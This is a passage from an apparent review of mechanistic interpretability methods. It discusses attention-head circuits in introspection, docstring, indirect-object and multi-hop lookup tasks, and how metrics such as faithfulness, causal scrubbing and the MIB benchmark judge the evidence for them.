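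*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun et al., 2026) tested whether models could locate a change to their own internal state. The prompt listed ten labelled words. In some runs, the researchers added a vector associated with a concept to the residual stream at one word. The model had to answer with that word's label, or "none" if nothing had changed. Average accuracy on altered runs was 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions.

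Zou and colleagues replaced each head's output at the final position with its output from an unaltered run. Replacing most heads' outputs made almost no difference, but replacing those of one or two heads in a single layer of each model lowered accuracy noticeably. They named these router heads (24.29 and 24.31 in Qwen3-4B, 17.24 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 29.1 and 29.11 in Gemma-3-12B). After an alteration, the router heads attend more to the token just after the altered word, not to the word itself, so an unidentified earlier head probably carried a trace of the change forward by one token.

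To test the heads' role, Zou and colleagues altered one word but forced the router heads to attend only to the token after a different word:

| Answer after redirecting attention | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position the heads were forced to read | 63% | 70% | 36% |
| The position that was actually altered | 2% | 4% | 28% |
| Another position | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| None | 33% | 18% | 31% |

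The model often reported an unaltered word. The alteration therefore seems to determine where the router heads attend, and what they copy from there identifies the position. In Gemma-3-12B, the heads have less control over the answer. With the labels 0 to 9 in order, the answer followed the real alteration more often than the redirected attention (47% against 36%), so other components probably carry the position too.

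A second group, the gate heads, affects whether the model reports any position. Restoring the unaltered outputs of 32 of these heads in Qwen3-4B raised the share of "none" answers from 38% to 82%. The share was still 76% when the router heads' outputs came from an altered run. In another test, Zou and colleagues gave the gate heads outputs from a run with one word altered and the router heads outputs from a run with a different word altered. Across the three models, the answer matched the word altered in the router heads' run in 38–40% of cases and the word altered in the gate heads' run in 3–5%. The two groups have different main roles, but the experiments don't show whether the gate heads act through the router heads' queries.

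### Several compositions in a small code model

A four-layer model with only attention heads, trained on ordinary text and Python code, can fill in a docstring, the text that documents a function. Suppose a function takes the arguments "load", "size" and "files", and its docstring already describes "load" and "size" on lines that begin with ":param". After the next ":param", the model should write "files".

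It could succeed by counting lines or by ruling out the names already described. On prompts with extra arguments that defeat both shortcuts, it was still right 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Patching and attention patterns suggest that two routes meet at the last ":param":

- In the function's definition, head 1.4 copies "size" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from the comma to "files". The vector at "files" now also encodes the argument before it.
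- In the docstring, head 0.2 adds ":param" to the vector at "size". At the last ":param", head 1.4 uses this match to attend to "size" and copies it.

Heads 3.0 and 3.6 then match "size" in their query with "size" in the key at "files", and copy "files" to the output. Head 1.4 acts through 2.0's values on one route and through the queries of 3.0 and 3.6 on the other, while 0.2 and 2.0 act through keys. These labels are inferred from the heads' behaviour, and testing each link separately with path patching would give stronger evidence for them.

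When the current token is a comma, head 1.4 behaves roughly like a previous-token head, and when it is ":param", the head behaves like an induction head. In short sequences of unrelated words, changing the current token was enough to switch the head's attention from one pattern to the other.

It also prefers the most recent docstring line. Swapping the position vectors of the two described arguments barely changed this preference, but swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at those words reversed it. Head 0.4 spreads its attention over all the tokens so far, so the weight on the first token shrinks as the text gets longer. Its output therefore gives a rough measure of position. A search for heads that carry argument names would miss this signal.

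Eight heads alone gave 42% accuracy, and adding three more raised it to 58%, slightly above the full model. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%. Some heads evidently reduce accuracy on the task, so matching the full model's accuracy doesn't show that the list of useful heads is complete.

### The same heads in other tasks

The clearest evidence that different tasks reuse the same heads comes from GPT-2 Medium, where Merullo and colleagues compared the circuits for the indirect object task and for questions about coloured objects. The circuits share 25 heads, 78% of the 32 that appear in either. The indirect object circuit also has three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, for a total of 29, and the colour circuit also has three content gatherer heads, for a total of 28. Two random sets of those sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads on average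 (29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1).

The shared heads are mainly at the start and end of the route, while the relays in the middle differ. On the colour questions, blocking the content gatherer heads from reading the question lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. Blocking random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

The inhibition heads are slightly unhelpful on colour questions, since replacing their outputs improved the logit difference by 1–3%. Forcing them and the negative mover head to attend to the wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7% and caused no new mistakes. The heads can therefore perform the same function in another task, but the experimenters had to supply the signal that the model did not produce.

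Both tasks require the model to copy one of several words from the prompt, so some overlap is unsurprising. As a counterexample, Merullo and colleagues point to the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years, which shares essentially no heads or specific behaviours with the model's indirect object circuit.

Newer work also finds late heads with a narrower use. In Gemma2 9B, *What's the plan?* (2026) traced rhyme information to heads 30.3 and 31.15, which attend to the last word of the first line and the newline after it. Replacing the outputs of these two heads had an effect similar to steering the rhyme directly, but the heads contributed little to question answering.

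Whether a relay exists can depend on the task. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) patched image tokens, question tokens and the last token in several models. For questions about relations between objects, information moved from the image tokens to the question tokens and then to the last token. For recognizing an object, it didn't pass through the question tokens. For locating an object, InternVL3.5-4B relayed information through the question tokens with natural images but not with synthetic ones, while LLaVA-1.5-7B did so with both.

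### Other prompts and model sizes

Some relays still work when the wording changes. Zou and colleagues chose their heads using the digits 0 to 9 in order, then tested them with letters, number words and shuffled labels. The reported position followed the router heads more often than the gate heads in every setting and model.

A circuit's general form can also carry over to a larger model, as it does for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Medium and in-context learning in the larger Gemma-2 models. The head numbers differ between models, though, so researchers have to search for the heads in each one.

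Results for rhyming are less consistent across models. In all three model families that Ma and Rui tested, rhyme information at the newline became easier to read with scale, but only Gemma-3-27B showed the handoff to that position. *What's the plan?* reports that Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, also uses the newline, and Ma and Rui cite similar evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The handoff therefore occurs in more than one model, but neither size nor model family reliably predicts it.

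Model size may also matter for the timing of rhymes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found features that seem to control when a model produces its rhyme. Strengthening them made models with more than 0.6 billion parameters rhyme more than two tokens early. The researchers suspect that these features act through the queries of heads that fetch the rhyme.

### Biases in this sample

Most of these cases come from short, templated prompts with a single correct answer, and researchers tend to choose tasks that the model does well. Bakalova and colleagues used five tasks on which Gemma-2 2B scored between 88% and 100%. Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately. These cases therefore probably underrepresent relays in long documents and in behaviour the model performs unreliably.

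Some searches also covered only the parts of the model where researchers expected to find the heads. Ma and Rui ranked only heads in layers 27 to 45, and only by their attention to the rhyme word. Zou and colleagues limited their search for gate heads to a few middle layers, but checked this choice in Gemma-3-12B by adding nine earlier layers. If the 32 heads had been selected at random, about 18 would have been in the added layers, but the search selected only five there for one intervention and two for the other. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* tested every head in the model.

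Expectations can affect the names of heads too. Oh and Demberg selected their heads by experiment but took the role names from an earlier account of a related task. They use "gate heads" for two separately chosen sets, one for producing reports and one for suppressing them. The two sets share only 16 to 18 of their 32 heads in each model.

A head's name usually describes one role on one set of prompts. In GPT-2 Medium, negative mover head 19.1 is the most important head for indirect objects, but on colour questions it attends mostly to the first token and has little effect. Writing "head 1.4 acts as an induction head at ':param'" is safer than calling it an induction head, because the same head does something else at a comma.

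## Judging the evidence for a route

After testing individual links, researchers usually combine them into one proposed circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour it explains. Most of these tests score the circuit as a whole, so it can score well even if one of its claimed routes is wrong.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for their 26 heads. Let $F(M)$ be the model's mean logit difference, and let $F(C)$ be the mean logit difference when only the circuit's heads work normally and every other head's output is replaced by its average over the three-name prompts. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in a set $K$, and $M \setminus K$ is the model without them.

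- **Faithfulness**: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness**: the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same heads, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every $K \subseteq C$.
- **Minimality**: every head $v$ matters in some situation, so $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large for at least one $K$.

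Suppose a model has two identical chains of heads, and either one alone is enough to produce the model's full logit difference of 3. A circuit with just the first chain is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that chain from both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 3, so the circuit is incomplete. The minimality test removes a set $K$ of other heads before removing the head being tested, because in a circuit with both chains, removing one head changes nothing unless the other chain is already gone.

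The indirect object circuit came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, reaching 87% of its performance. The gap also stayed small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test individually, so they also searched greedily for sets that made the gap as large as possible, adding one head at a time. Some of these sets produced a gap of 3.09. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain most of them. Every head accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar for minimality.

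A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model, so it would have ranked above the full circuit on faithfulness alone. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed it was less complete than the full circuit, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

None of these criteria tests the connections between heads. If heads 3.0, 8.6 and 9.9 are all in the circuit, the score is the same whether 8.6 gets its information from 3.0 or from another head in the circuit.

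### Causal scrubbing

In a faithfulness test, head 3.0 keeps its whole output, including information that isn't part of the claim. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022 and Brinkmann and colleagues used on their deduction heads, is stricter because it preserves only the claimed information:

1. State which paths matter and what information each one carries.
2. On each of those paths, replace the component's output with its output on another prompt that has the same claimed information but otherwise differs.
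3. On every other path, use the output from a random prompt.
4. Measure how much of the logit difference remains.

Suppose the claim is that head 3.0 sends only the position of the earlier "John". The replacement could come from "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", which repeats a different name at the same positions. If position normally contributes 2 to the logit difference and the name contributes 1, a faithfulness test retains all 3. Scrubbing retains about 2, because names from unrelated prompts contribute nothing on average. The claim therefore explains two thirds of the effect.

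A vague claim can still pass. If the claim is that head 3.0 sends everything about the prompt, only the original prompt qualifies as a replacement, so nothing changes and the score is perfect. The method also takes a lot of compute because there are so many paths.

### How the choice of test changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested their circuits in the same way. They then kept the indirect object circuit fixed and varied the test:

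| Change to the test | Effect on the share of performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Remove connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use outputs from a single three-name prompt instead of an average | Lower, though not reliably so for connections |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
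| Use prompts that mention the repeated name first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers can depend on whether you average before or after dividing. In an invented example with two prompts, the model's logit differences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

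The scores also varied widely between prompts. A few reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the model's logit difference on those prompts was close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model poorly on many individual prompts but still match it on average because its errors cancel.

Some of these choices change which connections belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing this signal with its value from another prompt (resample ablation) changes nothing, but setting it to zero (zero ablation) breaks the program. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation.

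Earlier researchers tested three automated methods for finding this model's circuit, and the methods appeared to miss part of it. However, the researchers had derived the correct circuit using zero ablation, while the methods used resample ablation or approximated it. When Miller and colleagues used a correct circuit that matched the methods' type of ablation, and applied all three methods to connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

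The 87% figure therefore depends on both the circuit and the test used. Miller and colleagues recommend removing connections if the claim is about connections, and testing only specific token positions if the claim names them. For most other choices, they see no single correct option, so researchers should report exactly what they did.

### Several accounts can pass the same test

Even when researchers agree on a test, more than one account may pass it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit can have several interpretations. Starting from a proposed algorithm leads to the same problem, because several algorithms can match the same network, and one algorithm can match different parts of it.

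These results come from toy models small enough to check every candidate, so they don't show how common the problem is in large models. But a similar ambiguity could easily arise in the running example. If ACDC keeps only one of two interchangeable heads, such as 7.9 and 8.6, the circuit could score equally well with either.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that discovery methods can recover structurally different circuits that implement the same computation, so finding different circuits doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanisms differ.

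A circuit may also pass a test because it contains parts that almost any task needs. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were consistent for a given task but overlapped heavily across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent. Much of the overlap came from shared MLPs, so the result is weaker evidence against routes through particular heads.

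### Benchmarks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks, models and contrast prompts. They score faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the contrast prompt's answer, and $m(\emptyset)$ is its value when every component is ablated. To avoid choosing one circuit size, they measure $f$ at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections and calculate two averages. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If $f$ were 0.5 for the smaller half of the sizes and 1.5 for the larger half, CPR would be 1, but CMD would be 0.5 because the circuits never match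 the model.

The correct circuit is unknown for most models, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do the indirect object task with a known circuit. For this model they report AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it (about 0.5 for guessing).

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 small (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
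| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with average outputs | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG with interpolated inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG with interpolated activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

All the columns are for the indirect object task. Exact patching reproduced GPT-2 small's behaviour best but ranked the known connections worse than chance. Information flow routes matched EAP-IG with interpolated inputs at finding the known circuit but reproduced behaviour far less well. Matching the output is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the right connections. The comparison is limited because only one model has a known circuit, and exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it.

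Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition on the benchmark that November. Combining the scores of several methods raised CPR for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with interpolated inputs. Values this far above 1 mean the circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the model did, so the circuits don't explain the model's actual performance. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but it did worse than ordinary EAP on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09.

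The entry most relevant to routes scored complete paths from input to output. On the same task, it had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5, which is not much better than random scores. Success on GPT-2 small is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on other models.

The benchmark also tests claims about content. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues distinguish a pointer to the correct option from the answer letter by changing both the position of the correct option and the letters. If an intervention changes only the pointer, the model should answer with the letter that the original prompt has at the new position. In Gemma-2 2B, on easy science questions, intervening on directions trained to represent the pointer produced the predicted answer in 76% of cases on average across layers and 88% at the best layer. Training selects these directions for their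 effect, so the checks for misleading subspaces are still needed.

### Auditing a claim about eight heads

*The Key Handoff*, from September 2026, claims that eight attention heads transmit most of a lookup in the hybrid model Nemotron-H. Only four of the model's 52 layers have attention. Most of the others are MLPs or recurrent layers, which keep a running memory of earlier text.

The lookup has two steps. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model must find "Alice" and then use her name as a key to find "garden". The researchers copied the residual vector at the last token, just before layer 40, from a donor prompt into a recipient prompt with different facts. The real prompts used codes and numbers, but the paper illustrates the design with names and places:

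| What the copied vector carries | Answer it should promote |
|---|---|
| The donor's finished answer | Office |
| The key, "Alice" | Garden |
| The row of the donor's fact in the list | Kitchen |

The recipient also contains a fourth place, the hall, which none of these accounts predicts. This controls for changes that raise every place equally.

To test what the vector carries, the researchers used a form of causal scrubbing, replacing the donor's vector with vectors from other donors that shared only one property with it. When the donors shared only the key, the key's answer rose relative to the recipient's other candidates by a factor of 3.42 ± 0.35. When the donors shared only the answer or only the row, it fell relative to those candidates, with factors of 0.62 ± 0.04 and 0.47 ± 0.02. This is good evidence that the vector carries the key, but it doesn't show that the key is all it carries.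 In a separate test, the row also had an effect, though a smaller one, of 0.36 ± 0.10 logits compared with 1.13 ± 0.12 for the key.

The researchers selected the layer and the eight heads by denoising and fixed them before testing on 200 new stories, so selection can't have inflated the test results. But the same program generated the discovery and test examples, so the test doesn't show that the heads do this in ordinary text.

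The main test covered two other hybrids as well, Granite-H and Nemotron-3 Nano. The scores below are for experiments that varied the donor's key. Each is the rise in the logit of the key's answer, minus the mean rise for the recipient's two alternatives, with a 95% interval:

| Intervention | Nemotron-H, layer 40 | Granite-H, layer 35 | Nemotron-3 Nano, layer 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole vector | 1.14 ± 0.10 | 1.09 ± 0.10 | 1.11 ± 0.13 |
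| Insert only the eight heads' changes | 1.18 ± 0.10 | 0.81 ± 0.08 | 1.04 ± 0.13 |
| Insert only the other 24 heads' changes | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.41 ± 0.05 | −0.12 ± 0.02 |
| Copy the vector, hold the eight heads fixed | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.35 ± 0.06 | 0.26 ± 0.04 |
| Copy the vector, hold all 32 heads fixed (residual bypass) | −0.10 ± 0.02 | −0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.43 ± 0.06 |
| Copy the vector, give all 32 heads their donor outputs | −0.61 ± 0.07 | −0.36 ± 0.08 | 0.16 ± 0.06 |

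In Nemotron-H, inserting the eight heads' changes into an otherwise unmodified run reproduced the whole effect, so these changes are sufficient. The score of 1.18 isn't meaningfully higher than 1.14, because the intervals overlap too much. Holding the eight heads fixed removed about 92% of the effect, so the other heads can't replace them here. Both tests treat the heads as a group, so they don't show that each one is needed.

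The residual bypass lets the copied vector continue along the residual stream but prevents the attention heads in that layer from responding to it. In Nemotron-H and Granite-H, this left no positive effect, which rules out a substantial route around the layer on this task. In Nemotron-3 Nano, with its later attention layer, 39% of the effect remained. The eight heads alone reproduced 93% ± 4 of the effect in that model. These two figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of a whole.

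Replacing the heads' outputs with those from the donor prompt removed most or all of the effect. The heads must therefore look up the answer in the recipient's facts rather than pass on an answer from the donor. The copied vector changed only the last position, and the fact about the garden came earlier, so the key probably acts through the heads' queries. The study didn't replace the queries separately to confirm this.

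The eight heads also beat every random set of eight tested from the same layer, 255 sets in Granite-H and 63 in Nemotron-3 Nano, giving p-values of 1/256 and 1/64. Eight heads can be chosen from 32 in about 10.5 million ways, so this shows that the chosen set is unusual, not that it is the best. The weak effect of the other 24 heads together is more informative, though in Granite-H those heads had a considerable effect. The chosen eight reproduced only 75% ± 4 of the total there, so the claim that they reproduce "most" of the effect is weaker for that model.

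These percentages are shares of the copied vector's effect, not of the model's normal ability to answer. In Nemotron-H, the predicted answer ranked first among seven candidates in 42% of cases with the whole vector, 40% with only the eight heads' changes, and 4% in the unmodified run.

The evidence for the senders is weaker. The researchers swapped the outputs of three recurrent layers for those from a donor whose key was "Bob". This left 10% ± 20 of the lookup for "Alice" and created 31% ± 9 of the lookup for "Bob". Swapping three comparison layers left 72% ± 9 of the "Alice" lookup but created almost as much of the "Bob" lookup, 26% ± 3. The chosen layers are therefore clearly important for keeping the original key, but it's unclear whether they matter more than other layers for supplying a new one. In Granite-H, part of the effect of swapping recurrent outputs bypassed the eight heads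 and still reached the answer, and the researchers couldn't explain how.

The study gives strong evidence that eight heads in layer 40 of Nemotron-H together carry nearly all of this copied vector's effect on the lookup. It gives weaker evidence for a complete route from particular recurrent layers through those heads, or that the same small group is enough in every hybrid model.

### A reviewer's checklist

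| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| The claim specifies the heads, inputs, positions and a result that would refute it | A story that fits any result |
| The researchers chose the heads and thresholds before testing on new examples | A score inflated by selection |
| The test changes connections, not just whole heads | Mistaking a list of important heads for a route |
| The result holds with another suitable replacement and another way of averaging | Mistaking an effect of the test for a property of the model |
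| The paper reports the spread across prompts | Opposite errors that cancel in the average |
| The circuit and the model still agree after losing the same heads | Missing duplicates and backup heads |
| Inserting only the heads' changes reproduces the effect, and holding the heads fixed removes it | Confusing heads that can carry the information with heads the model needs |
| The effect disappears when every head in the layer is held fixed | Missing a route around the layer |
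| Many random sets of the same size, from the same layers, have less effect | Crediting the chosen heads with an effect that any heads would have |
| The effect survives when only the claimed information is preserved | Naming the wrong content |
| The paper states what each percentage is a share of | Presenting part of an intervention's effect as part of the whole behaviour |
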